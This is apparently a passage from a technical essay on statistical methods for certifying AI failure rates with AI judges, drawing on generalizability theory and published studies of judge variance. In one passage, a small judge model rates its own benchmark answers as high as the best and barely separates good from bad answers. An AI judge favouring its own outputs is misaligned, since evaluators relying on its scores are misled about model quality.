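The test uses this relation in reverse. To certify a failure rate below α, the analyst compares the flagged rate with a shifted limit, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α. Because TPR and FPR are themselves estimates, the analyst also needs a wider safety margin. Let n be the number of outputs that the AI judge labels, and let m₁ and m₀ be the numbers of failures and sound outputs among the human labels. The flagged rate must be below

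α′ − z × √( α′(1−α′)/n + α² × TPR(1−TPR)/m₁ + (1−α)² × FPR(1−FPR)/m₀ ),

again with z = 1.645 for a 5% risk. The first term under the root shrinks as the AI judge labels more outputs. The other two shrink only with more human labels.

In their main simulation, Feng and colleagues used 100 human labels, 10,000 AI labels and a failure-rate limit of 25%. A system at that limit would have about 25 failures among the 100 human labels, but a system with a failure rate of 6.8% would have only about seven. If the judge catches four of the seven, the estimate of TPR is 57%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 90%. Even if we knew that FPR was exactly 0.01, a flagged rate of 5% could then mean a true failure rate anywhere between about 4.5% and 23%. At a failure rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that the 100 labels contain no failures, in which case TPR cannot be estimated.

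This uncertainty can decide whether the system passes. Suppose the limit is 10%, the judge is the same, and the human labels include 7 failures and 93 sound outputs. If TPR and FPR were known exactly, the cutoff for the flagged rate would be 6.5%, and a system with 5% of its outputs flagged would pass. When the same values are estimated from the 100 human labels, the cutoff is 3.5% and the system fails. Labelling a million more outputs with the AI judge would barely change that cutoff.

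Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap". They prove that, with many AI labels, the test with estimated rates always rejects more good systems than the test with known rates. They also derive a condition for when the AI judge is worth using. For a true failure rate of 6.8% and a limit of 10%, a judge with an FPR of 0.01 has to catch about 76% of failures. The judge in the example catches 60%, so the analyst would do better to ignore it and count failures in the 100 human labels. However, the condition is a large-sample approximation, and the example has only seven failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas may lose precision when failures are rare, as they should be in any system that somebody wants to certify as safe.

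They also tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, with judges from the LLaMA family. The risk of certifying a bad system stayed near the intended 5%. The correction beat direct counting by a wide margin when the judge was good, but not when it was poor. On the toxic comments, a judge that combined several prompts had a higher TPR and a lower FPR than either of two single-prompt judges.

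Blind spots matter less here than in claim filtering because the formula needs only the judge's average TPR, not which failures it misses, provided that the human-labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs under test. Reusing an old TPR can make the estimate wrong. Suppose a developer measures a TPR of 0.60 on one model and then trains a new model to satisfy the same judge. The remaining failures may be mostly of the kind the judge misses. If TPR has fallen to 0.30, a flagged rate of 5% means a true failure rate of 13.8%.

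### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a small set of trusted human labels with a large set of labels from an AI judge. In its simplest form, the analyst takes the AI judge's flagged rate on the large set and adds the human flagged rate minus the AI judge's flagged rate on the small set. Suppose the AI judge flags 5% of 10,000 outputs. In the small set of 100, humans find seven failures, while the AI judge flags four of those and one sound output. The estimate is 5% + (7 − 5)/100, or 7%.

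In this example, the method has a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points without estimating TPR or FPR, compared with 2.6 for counting the human labels alone and 3.0 for the TPR/FPR correction. The correction is less precise than simple counting because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR, and leaves out the direct evidence that 7 of 100 randomly chosen outputs were failures.

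This agrees with Feng and colleagues, who found that prediction-powered methods usually beat their own correction, especially with poor judges, but did not beat the version with known TPR and FPR. They argue that their approach tells users what is wrong with a judge and helps them choose a better one. That is an advantage for someone designing an evaluation, but someone who only needs the failure rate should probably use prediction-powered inference.

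### Judges that abstain or escalate

An analyst can also let the AI judge decline the cases it is likely to get wrong. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) do this for comparisons, where a judge picks the better of two responses. They guarantee that when the AI judge gives a verdict, it agrees with the human label with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set.

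The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the analyst starts with a strict value and counts how often the judge disagrees with the human labels on the calibration comparisons above it. The analyst then computes an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate, at confidence level 1 − δ, and keeps lowering the threshold while the bound stays below α. For example, with 300 comparisons above the threshold, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.10, the judge may disagree with the human labels on at most 36.

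A language model's stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether people would agree with its verdict. Jung and colleagues instead show the model a few examples of one person's preferences, ask for a verdict, and repeat this with examples from other people. The more these simulated annotators agree, the higher the confidence. If a small model isn't confident enough, the comparison goes to a larger one, and if none of the models is confident enough, the system abstains.

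On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with the human label about 78% of the time when it had to judge every comparison. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits, in line with the chosen 90% confidence level. Fewer than a fifth of these verdicts came from GPT-4, and the rest came from cheaper models.

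"Human agreement" means different things in Jung and colleagues' datasets. For summaries of Reddit posts, it means agreement with the majority of several annotators. The Chatbot Arena data have one human label per comparison, so the guarantee there covers agreement with whoever labeled it. They later collected three to five labels for each comparison. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority on the comparisons that the system judged, and 82% on those it declined to judge. Even a judge that always matched the majority would therefore disagree with a randomly chosen annotator on about a tenth of the comparisons that the system judged.

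The system was right to decline the more contested cases, but somebody still has to judge them. A safety certificate based only on the cases the AI judge accepted would leave out many of the cases people disagree about most.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a similar procedure for factual questions. The AI judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains. With an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of questions on which one judge gave a verdict from 7% to 82% in a set of Google search questions.

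For these results, the ground truth came from another AI model, with 7 billion parameters, which compared each answer with a reference answer and decided whether they matched. Badshah and colleagues also tried two mechanical rules for matching. On the same search questions, with a different judge and a 15% limit on the error rate, 56% of answers were judged when the AI model defined the truth and 0% under either mechanical rule. The mechanical rules were probably too strict, since they mark a correct answer as wrong if its wording differs too much from the reference. As in the held-out tests of claim filtering, the average error rate stayed within the limit under every definition of the truth.

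The proof covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main results come from searching many pairs and keeping the one that lets the judge give the most verdicts. A stricter version accounts for the search, but it cuts the 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues argue that this version is far too pessimistic because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same items, and the observed error rates support their argument. Anyone who wants the proven guarantee would still have to use the stricter version or fix the thresholds beforehand.

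### Predicting human ratings from an AI judge's scores

Many AI judges give a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to turn such a rating into an interval that should contain the human rating 90% of the time. The method uses a calibration set to learn how human ratings relate to the probabilities that the AI judge assigns to each possible rating.

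The narrower the interval, the more informative the AI rating. For 1,600 news summaries judged by GPT-4o mini, the method Sheng and colleagues recommend gave intervals with an average width of 0.69 points for factual consistency and 2.62 points for coherence. The scale is only four points wide, so the coherence intervals exclude very little. Coverage was close to 90% in both cases. On sets of about 200 reasoning problems, coverage was only about 85%, which they attribute to the small calibration sets. Widening the intervals to the nearest possible rating raised it to between 87% and 90%.

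The midpoint of the interval can also serve as a corrected rating. GPT-4o mini's raw ratings for fluency were off by almost two points on average, and the midpoints were off by about half a point. Most of the error was therefore systematic and could be removed by comparison with human ratings. The correction improved the ranking of the summaries much less. The rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order, rose only from 0.22 to 0.34. A judge that is too harsh on everything is much easier to correct than one that disagrees with people about which summaries are good.

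### When one person supplies the trusted labels

All of these corrections treat some label as the truth. For the news summaries, that label is the average rating from three people, and another three might have given a different average. Sheng and colleagues warn that if teachers underrate essays written in certain styles, intervals calibrated on their marks may also be too low for those essays. Feng and colleagues state that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate.

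If the trusted labels come from one person, the correction leaves that person's own errors in the estimate. Suppose a physician labels the trusted outputs in the TPR/FPR example, overlooks a quarter of the real failures and never raises a false alarm. The correction turns a flagged rate of 5% into a failure rate of 6.8%, but this is the rate of failures the physician would report. The true rate is 0.068/0.75, or about 9.1%.

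To correct the physician's labels in the same way, the analyst would need the physician's own TPR, and so another source of truth to measure it against, such as an answer key where one exists. For subjective tasks, Feng and colleagues suggest that future methods may have to treat the truth as unobserved and estimate it from several people's noisy labels. More than one person must then label the same items, because the analyst cannot tell from one person's labels how much of a verdict is due to the item and how much to the person.

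## Splitting judgments into item, judge and occasion variance

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation in judgments comes from the things judged and how much from other sources, such as who judged them and when. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963, and with Harinder Nanda they gave the full account in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. They were concerned with educational and psychological tests, where a pupil's mark depends partly on the examiner. Older test theory put all such influences into a single error term. Generalizability theory estimates them separately, which requires several judges to rate the same items.

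A *facet* is a source of variation in a measurement, such as judges, items or occasions. Cronbach and colleagues reasoned that any one rating is a sample from many, because a rating from another judge or another day would have been just as acceptable. They redefined reliability as "accuracy of generalization" (quoted in Shavelson and Webb, 1981, *Generalizability Theory*), meaning how well the observed score represents the *universe score*, the average over all acceptable observations.

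The *universe of judges* contains every judge whose verdicts the user of a certificate would accept as equally good. Each user chooses this universe, so an item has no single true score. For dosage advice, a hospital might accept any licensed pharmacist as a judge, while a regulator might accept only toxicologists. The same output could then have different universe scores for the hospital and the regulator.

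### The model

The theory is easiest to follow with numerical ratings, so suppose that each judge rates how dangerous an output is, from 0 to 10. The rating of item i by judge j on occasion o is an overall mean μ plus seven effects:

X_ijo = μ + ν_i + ν_j + ν_o + ν_ij + ν_io + ν_jo + ν_ijo

The item effect ν_i is the item's universe score minus μ. The judge effect ν_j is the judge's average rating over all items and occasions, minus μ. It measures *severity*, a judge's tendency to be stricter or more lenient than other judges. The *item-by-judge interaction* ν_ij is the disagreement about a particular item that remains after removing severity. Suppose an output has a universe score of 8 and a judge usually rates one point above the average judge, so we would expect a 9. If this judge knows nothing about drug interactions and keeps giving the output a 5, the interaction is 5 − 9 = −4.

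Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* describes the same model for writing tests, with pupils in place of outputs and essay topics in place of occasions. The effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of single ratings is the sum of seven *variance components*, one for each effect.

| Component | What it means for a safety rating |
|---|---|
| Item, σ²(i) | Some outputs are more dangerous than others by the average judge's standard. This is the signal. |
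| Judge, σ²(j) | Some judges rate everything higher than others do. |
| Occasion, σ²(o) | On some days every judge is stricter, perhaps after a widely reported accident. |
| Item by judge, σ²(ij) | A judge rates certain outputs higher or lower than severity alone would predict. Blind spots belong here. |
| Item by occasion, σ²(io) | On some days all the judges see one kind of output differently, such as dosage advice after news of an overdose. |
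| Judge by occasion, σ²(jo) | One judge is harsher than usual on one day. |
| Residual, σ²(ijo) | The three-way interaction, slips of attention and everything else. |

A *G study* estimates these components. A crossed design, in which every judge rates every item on every occasion, is best because it lets the analyst separate all seven. A *D study* then uses the estimates to predict the precision of a planned design, which may have more or fewer judges.

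### Four outputs and three judges

In a small example, three judges rate the same four outputs once each, all on the same afternoon, so the model leaves out occasion for now.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Output 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Output 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Output 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Judge mean | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The analyst starts with three mean squares, the standard quantities in an analysis of variance.

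1. The item means 3, 6, 8 and 7 have a variance of 4.67. Multiplying by the number of judges, 3, gives a mean square for items of 14.
2. The judge means 5, 6 and 7 have a variance of 1. Multiplying by the number of items, 4, gives a mean square for judges of 4.
3. If items and judges had purely additive effects, each rating would equal its item mean plus its judge mean minus 6. Eight of the twelve ratings fit exactly. The other four, two each for outputs 2 and 3, are off by one point. The squared misses add up to 4, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives a residual mean square of 0.667.

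The item mean square is too large to use directly. Even if all outputs were equally dangerous, their means over three judges would differ a little because of the residual. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the usual estimators, which subtract this contribution:

item component = (14 − 0.667)/3 = 4.44

judge component = (4 − 0.667)/4 = 0.83

residual component = 0.67

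The residual here combines the item-by-judge interaction with slips. The analyst would need a second round of ratings to tell them apart.

### Ranking outputs and passing a limit

How much error these ratings contain depends on how they are used. A developer might only want to know which outputs are worst, to review those first. If the same judges rate every output, a strict judge raises all the ratings together and leaves the order unchanged. *Relative error* therefore includes only the parts of a rating that can change how outputs compare. With one judge, its variance in the example is the residual, 0.67.

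Other decisions compare a rating with a fixed limit. The relevant error is then *absolute error*, the difference between the observed rating and the universe score. It includes severity. With one judge, its variance is 0.83 + 0.67 = 1.50, so a typical rating is off by about 1.2 points.

Each kind of error has a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. The *generalizability coefficient* uses relative error and the *index of dependability*, written Φ, uses absolute error. For the average of n judges they are

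generalizability coefficient = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(residual)/n)

Φ = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(j)/n + σ²(residual)/n)

For one judge, the first is 4.44/5.11 = 0.87 and the second is 4.44/5.94 = 0.75. Averaging over three judges raises them to 0.95 and 0.90.

A certificate is an absolute claim because it states that the failure rate is below a given limit. Suppose an output fails if its danger rating is 7 or more. Judge 1 finds one failure among the four outputs, judge 2 finds two and judge 3 finds three. Judge 2's failure rate is twice judge 1's, but a study that reported only their rank correlation would show perfect agreement, because both judges rank the outputs in the same order.

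Severity can also distort a ranking if each output goes to a different judge, because outputs rated by strict judges look worse than those rated by lenient ones. Shavelson and Webb note that relative and absolute error become the same in such a design. The distinction between the two errors matters most when one judge or one panel rates everything.

Both coefficients depend on the item variance as well as on the judges. If nearly all outputs were about equally safe, the item component might be 0.50 instead of 4.44, and the generalizability coefficient for one judge would fall from 0.87 to 0.43 even though the judges behaved the same way. For this reason, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan recommends reporting the variance components as well.

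The same paper reanalyses a California science test on which three raters marked five practical tasks. The raters differed very little, but pupils who did well on one task often did badly on another. Fifteen ratings, from three raters on five tasks, gave a score with an index of dependability of 0.70. The D study predicted 0.80 from only ten ratings, with one rater marking ten tasks. Extra ratings help when they sample more of the facet that causes most of the error.

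There is also a version of Φ for a particular limit λ, which adds (μ − λ)², the squared distance between the mean rating and the limit, to both the numerator and the denominator. The reasoning is that judges seldom disagree about which side of the limit an output falls on if the output is far from it. Suppose the mean is known to be 6 and the limit is 9, with the components from the example. Then

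Φ(9) = (4.44 + 9)/(4.44 + 9 + 1.50) = 0.90.

A high Φ(9) is a poor guide to whether a certificate is sound, because most outputs are far from the score limit and raise Φ(9), while the failure rate depends on the few that are close to it. If the effects are normally distributed, a judge of average severity puts about 9% of outputs over the score limit. A judge one standard deviation (0.91 points) stricter puts 18% over it, and one equally more lenient puts 4% over it. With a 10% limit on failures and plenty of items, the system would usually be certified on the lenient judge's scores but not on the strict judge's.

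### A fixed judge or a universe of judges

A facet is *random* if the conditions in the study represent a larger universe, and *fixed* if the claim is only about those conditions. In practice, the judge is random if someone repeating the measurement could use any other judge from the universe, and fixed if they would have to use the same one.

With a fixed judge, the target is what this judge would say on average over occasions. Personal quirks are then part of the right answer, so the item-by-judge interaction moves from error to signal:

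signal variance = σ²(i) + σ²(ij)

The judge's severity also stops counting as error. The measurement becomes more reliable because the claim is narrower. In the writing example in Brennan's module, with three essay topics and two raters, treating the topics as fixed raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. The essays and marks are the same, but the examiner can no longer generalize from them to how the pupils would do on other topics.

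The conformal guarantee that "judge A would accept the output with probability at least 90%" is a claim about a fixed judge. That is fine if the user wants judge A's opinion. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, makes a similar point about programs that mark essays. The owner of such a program may care only about that program, but a customer may reasonably ask how well any single program would do.

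The written instructions that judges follow can also be treated as either fixed or a sample. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, by Huebner, Skar and Huang, analyses 419 school texts that two raters marked on eight scales, including spelling, vocabulary and organization. The scales were meant to cover the most important aspects of a text, which is a reason to treat them as fixed. But specialists in second-language teaching would probably have written different scales, with more detail on grammar, so for a claim about writing in general, the eight scales look more like a sample. Likewise, a safety team that writes one set of labelling instructions has to decide whether "safe" means safe by those instructions or by any that a competent team might have written.

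One objection to random facets is that researchers hardly ever draw judges at random. Jane Loevinger argued in 1965 that psychologists had chosen their test items by expert selection, so statistics based on random sampling did not match what they did. Shavelson and Webb answer with exchangeability, the same idea that supports the conformal guarantee. An analyst can treat a facet as random if the conditions missing from the study could have taken the place of those in it. This requirement is weaker than random sampling, but it can still fail. Three colleagues who trained together may be exchangeable with other members of their team but not with reviewers at another company.

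AI 800-3, a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a parallel distinction for items. NIST's summary, *New Report*, separates *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy treats items as fixed, while generalized accuracy treats them as random. In an analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the two estimates were similar, but the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they also accounted for the choice of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

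A failure rate can mean the rate that one named judge would report or the average rate over a universe of judges. The best estimate may be the same for both, but the average needs a wider interval. Certificates usually treat the items as random and the judge as fixed, so their margin of error allows for a different sample of outputs but not for a different judge. An analyst with only one judge cannot calculate the wider interval, because one judge's data don't show how much judges differ.

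Fixing both the judge and the occasion would make no sense, because every repetition would then reproduce the same rating of an output and the error would be zero by definition.

### Why a single judge looks too reliable

If only judge 1 had rated the four outputs, the ratings would be 2, 5, 7 and 6, with a variance of 4.67. Judge 2's ratings have a variance of 6.67 and judge 3's a variance of 4.00. The three variances average 5.11, which is the item component plus the residual (4.44 + 0.67). An analyst with one column of ratings cannot separate these two components, and so mistakes the item-by-judge interaction for real differences between outputs. A judge's severity does not affect the variance, because it adds the same amount to every rating in the column.

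Brennan calls this "the problem of one". A *hidden facet* has many possible conditions in the universe but only one in the data. The analysis treats the facet as fixed, even if the analyst didn't intend that, and therefore understates the error and overstates the coefficients.

The obvious way to check a single judge is to ask for the same ratings again on another day. The correlation between the two rounds is roughly

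(σ²(i) + σ²(ij)) / (σ²(i) + σ²(ij) + σ²(io) + σ²(ijo)),

as Brennan shows for examiners who mark the same work twice. The interaction is in the numerator, so a judge with strong and stable quirks gets a high score.

These invented variance components illustrate the size of the effect: 4.20 for items, 0.63 for judges, 0.10 for occasions, 0.40 for item by judge, 0.24 for item by occasion, 0.20 for judge by occasion and 0.27 for the residual. The table gives the coefficients that different studies would report, on average, for a single rating by one judge.

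| Design of the study | Generalizability coefficient | Index of dependability |
|---|---|---|
| One judge on several occasions | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Several judges on one occasion | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Several judges on several occasions | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Only the last row is right for a user who would accept any judge on any day. The one-judge study overstates dependability most, because it misses differences in severity between judges and counts the item-by-judge interaction as signal.

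A single occasion causes the same problem. When all the judges work on one afternoon, anything that affects them all that day looks like a property of the outputs. If a news story has made them all nervous about dosage advice, they rate it as more dangerous than they usually would. The item component then comes out at 4.20 + 0.24, or 4.44, as in the four-by-three example. A judge's bad mood counts as permanent severity, which raises the judge component from 0.63 to 0.83. The day's general strictness, with a component of 0.10, shifts every rating equally and disappears from the analysis.

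An AI judge can have a retest correlation of 1 if its settings make it return the same answer whenever it sees the same output. This removes the occasion variance, but the item-by-judge interaction is as large as ever. The system also still depends on human judgment, as Brennan points out for computerised marking. Experts had to decide on the rules, and different experts might have produced a different program. A program that learns from examples depends on which examples it saw, so Brennan recommends training it on several sets and comparing the results. In studies that compare a marking program with people, analysts usually treat the people as a sample and the program as fixed. The analysis then counts error only in the human marks, which gives the program an unearned advantage.

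A study of disaster survivors shows how large a hidden facet can be. Goldine Gleser and colleagues had two interviewers talk to each of 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Shavelson and Webb report variance components of 1.84 for survivors, 1.82 for survivor by interviewer, 0.27 for survivor by rater and 1.58 for the residual. The generalizability coefficient for one interviewer and one rater was 0.33. If the researchers had used a single interviewer and correlated the two raters' scores, they would have mistaken the survivor-by-interviewer variance for differences between survivors. The expected correlation would have been about (1.84 + 1.82)/5.51, or 0.66, which is twice the actual reliability, and adding raters would not have corrected the error.

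Repeating the study doesn't help either. If ten teams each test a different single judge and all find retest correlations near 0.90, each figure contains the same interaction, and so does their average. Brennan stresses that the error comes from the study's design, so a larger sample with the same design doesn't remove it.

Adjudication can hide disagreement even when two judges have rated every item. Exam boards often call in a third rater if the first two differ by more than a point, and the final pair of ratings then usually differs by a point at most. Brennan calculates that if 36% of the final pairs are one point apart and the rest agree, the standard error of their average is only 0.30 points, however far apart the original ratings were. A safety team that settles disagreements by joint review should therefore keep each person's first verdict, which takes almost no effort, so that a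 G study can use it.

The remedy is to have at least two judges rate some of the same items, if possible on at least two occasions. These ratings can come from a separate study, smaller than the calibration set, which gives approximate variance components for the main data if its judges and items resemble those in the main data.

If no such study exists, the analyst can sometimes report a range. Brennan gives a made-up example of an essay test that always has one narrative topic and one persuasive topic. The two types are fixed, but the particular topics change between tests. With only one topic of each type, the analyst cannot separate the effects of topic and type. Treating both as random gives a generalizability coefficient of 0.63, and treating both as fixed gives 0.85. The right value, 0.73, lies between them. A panel that always has one physician and one pharmacist has the same structure,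 since the professions are fixed but the people can change. For a lone judge on a single occasion, the range is useless because treating the judge as fixed gives a coefficient of 1 and there are no data for calculating the other end.

### Blind spots, yes-or-no verdicts and small panels

Generalizability theory does not assume normal distributions, and its additive model always fits in the sense that the residual takes up whatever is left over. But each variance component is an average over the whole universe, and very different patterns of error can produce the same average. A judge who rates 2% of outputs six points too low and the rest correctly adds about 0.71 to the interaction variance, as does a judge who is off by 0.84 points on every output, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The second judge is slightly noisy, while the first may be missing an entire category of dangerous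 advice. Telling them apart requires looking at which items the judges disagreed about.

Yes-or-no verdicts fit the model less well than ratings do. If we record ratings of 7 or more in the four-by-three example as 1 (unsafe) and all others as 0, the verdicts for the four outputs are (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,1) and (0,1,1). The same calculation on these verdicts gives the following results.

| | Ratings from 0 to 10 | Yes-or-no verdicts |
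|---|---|---|
| Item share of variance | 75% | 45% |
| Judge share | 14% | 9% |
| Residual share | 11% | 45% |
| Generalizability coefficient, one judge | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Index of dependability, one judge | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The same judges still report one, two and three failures. Much of the new residual comes from severity. Output 4 had ratings of 6, 7 and 8, exactly what the additive model predicts from the judges' severities, but the limit of 7 turns them into one "safe" and two "unsafe". Output 1 is so far below the limit that severity doesn't change any judge's verdict. On a yes-or-no scale, severity therefore affects only borderline outputs, and the analysis counts much of it as item-by-judge interaction. A small judge component for binary verdicts doesn't show that the judges are about equally strict. The component also depends on how many outputs are near the limit, so it may not carry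 over to a safer or more dangerous system.

Generalized linear mixed models are one way to handle yes-or-no verdicts. They add the item, judge and occasion effects on an underlying scale, then convert the total into the probability of each verdict. A strict judge can therefore shift the total by the same amount for every item and still change only the borderline verdicts. NIST uses these models for right-or-wrong answers to benchmark questions, with a difficulty for each question. The models need more assumptions than simple averages do, although analysts can check some of those assumptions against the data. For a certificate, analysts must also convert the results back to the yes-or-no scale, on which the failure rate is defined.

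Small panels are a more stubborn problem. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory. They give a formula for the sampling variance of an estimate, which for the judge component in the example is

(1/4²) × (2 × 4²/2 + 2 × 0.667²/6) = 1.01.

The standard error is the square root, about 1.0, which is larger than the estimate of 0.83. Rating more outputs barely reduces the error. With the same components, three judges and 1,000 outputs, it would still be about 0.83, because the analyst has seen the severity of only three judges. In simulations that Shavelson and Webb review, stable estimates for a facet needed at least eight conditions, which here means eight judges.

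Variance estimates can even be negative, although a true variance cannot. If the mean square for judges in the example had been 0.50, the estimated judge component would have been (0.50 − 0.667)/4, or −0.04. This happens easily when a facet has few conditions and its true variance is small. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero and using the zero in any later calculation, which is convenient but biases the estimates. Bayesian methods rule out negative values but require assuming a distribution for the components before seeing the data. With either method, a judge component near zero from a panel of three is weak evidence that the next judge will be equally strict.

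## How much human and AI judges vary

Several research groups have measured how much verdicts depend on who gives them. Their estimates of the judge's share of the variance range from almost zero to more than 90%, partly because some studies analyze the variance of a single verdict and others analyze the variance of a benchmark's average score. Averaging over many items largely cancels out the differences between them, but it doesn't remove the effect of a judge's severity.

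### Three AI judges on a safety benchmark

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe answers on subjects such as self-harm and violent crime. The non-profit MLCommons publishes the benchmark and funded the study. Four models gave 141 usable responses to 36 test prompts. Three AI judges labelled the responses, using five wordings of the instructions and repeating each request eight times. Messing calls the combined uncertainty from judges, wordings, items and repetitions "total evaluation error".

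| Source | Share of the variance of the benchmark's average |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item by judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt wording by judge | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The shares would be very different for a single verdict. Messing's formula divides the item-by-judge component by 141 because each judge's disagreements about particular items partly cancel out in an average over 141 items. It does not divide the judge component, because a strict judge is strict on all 141. Without the division, the item-by-judge component is about 54 times as large as the judge component (16.7 × 141 / 43.8).

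About 94% of the responses were clearly safe, and even a strict judge accepts those. Most of the variance came from the other 6%, where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. Much of their difference in severity therefore counts as item-by-judge interaction.

Six percent of 141 is about eight responses, which could be enough to decide whether a system is certified. If all 141 responses had come from one system, a pass/fail test for a failure rate below 5% would allow at most two failures. The system would pass if the judge rejected only two of the eight and fail if the judge rejected all of them.

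Testing ten times as many responses would reduce the standard error of the average by only about a fifth, because the judge and prompt-by-judge components would stay the same. The usual standard error leaves out both components. Across this study and another on political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so corrected confidence intervals would be two to three times as wide.

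A larger sample can make the usual interval more misleading, because it narrows the interval around one judge's opinion. In a test on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, Messing treated the average over three judges and five wordings as the right answer. A 95% interval based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained that answer only 78% of the time.

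Messing treats the judges as fixed, arguing that evaluators choose judge models deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of models. The 43.8% therefore describes the differences among these three judges. An analyst who treated them as a sample from a larger population would normally divide the squared differences between them by two instead of three, which would raise the judge's share to about 54%. Both figures rest on only three judges, but no single judge was responsible for the result. The three judge-related terms made up 73% of the variance with the full panel and 68–83% after Messing dropped any one judge.

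For comparison, Messing also analysed MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with an answer key. With no judge involved, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average.

### Why the shares differ between studies

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate both kinds of percentage from the same data. Five language models answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and each model judged all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance components of a single score were 0.634 for questions, 0.076 for differences between repeated answers, 0.339 for judges and 0.564 for the residual. Judges accounted for 0.339/1.613, or 21%, of the total variance.

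Averaging over 80 questions divides every variance component except the judge's by 80. The other three components then total 0.016, and the judge's share becomes 0.339/0.355, or more than 95%. Zhu and colleagues found that, for all five models, the choice of judge accounted for over 94% of the variance of the benchmark score when one judge scored one answer per question. This does not mean that a judge's severity explains 94% of any particular verdict.

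The study's other benchmark, MindEval, has 50 simulated conversations about mental health. They all test the same skills, so they vary little in difficulty, and judges account for a larger share of the variation in a single score.

Two studies of essay marking can be compared on the same basis. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges mark 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, after writing down the hypotheses and an analysis plan. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared seven AI judges with two trained human examiners on 120 pieces of writing by 30 students of Chinese. The table divides the variance of a single score into three parts, calculated from the published components.

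| Judges and task | Differences in the work judged | Judge severity | Judge interactions and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, MT-Bench | 24–44% | 18–29% | 35–50% |
| Zhu and colleagues, MindEval | 3–17% | 32–73% | 18–51% |
| Sunkavalli, Brazilian essays | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| Song and colleagues, AI judges, stories | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Song and colleagues, AI judges, emails | 56% | 0% | 44% |
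| Song and colleagues, two examiners, stories | 68% | 13% | 18% |
| Song and colleagues, two examiners, emails | 79% | 8% | 13% |

The AI judges in the Chinese study barely differed in overall severity, perhaps because they had received sample answers with marks, whereas Sunkavalli's judges had only a description of the marking scheme. But the AI judges in the Chinese study agreed less than the two examiners about which work was better. Their severity also depended on the task, which an overall average can hide because a judge may be strict on one task and lenient on another. The interaction between judge and task made up 7% of the variance for stories and 14% for emails, compared with almost nothing for the examiners.

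The comparison with humans is weak because it includes only two examiners, too few to generalize from. The AI judges included models as old as ChatGPT-3.5, and current models may behave differently.

Some of what these studies count as severity may also be favouritism. Zhu and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest model in the panel, gave its own MT-Bench answers an average of 8.0, which tied it for first place in its own scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 6.0, and the panel ranked them last. Qwen gave all five models between 7.9 and 8.0, so it hardly distinguished between good and bad answers. A developer who used Qwen as the only judge could not have told from its scores that the other judges rated one model much worse.

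Zhu and colleagues propose assigning the judges in rotation, so that each scores an equal share of the answers. Differences in their average severity then cancel out relative to the full panel, and each answer needs only one verdict. With five verdicts per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials when a single randomly chosen judge did the scoring, compared with 20% under rotation. Rotation does not cancel disagreements about particular items, and it cannot reveal errors that all the judges share.

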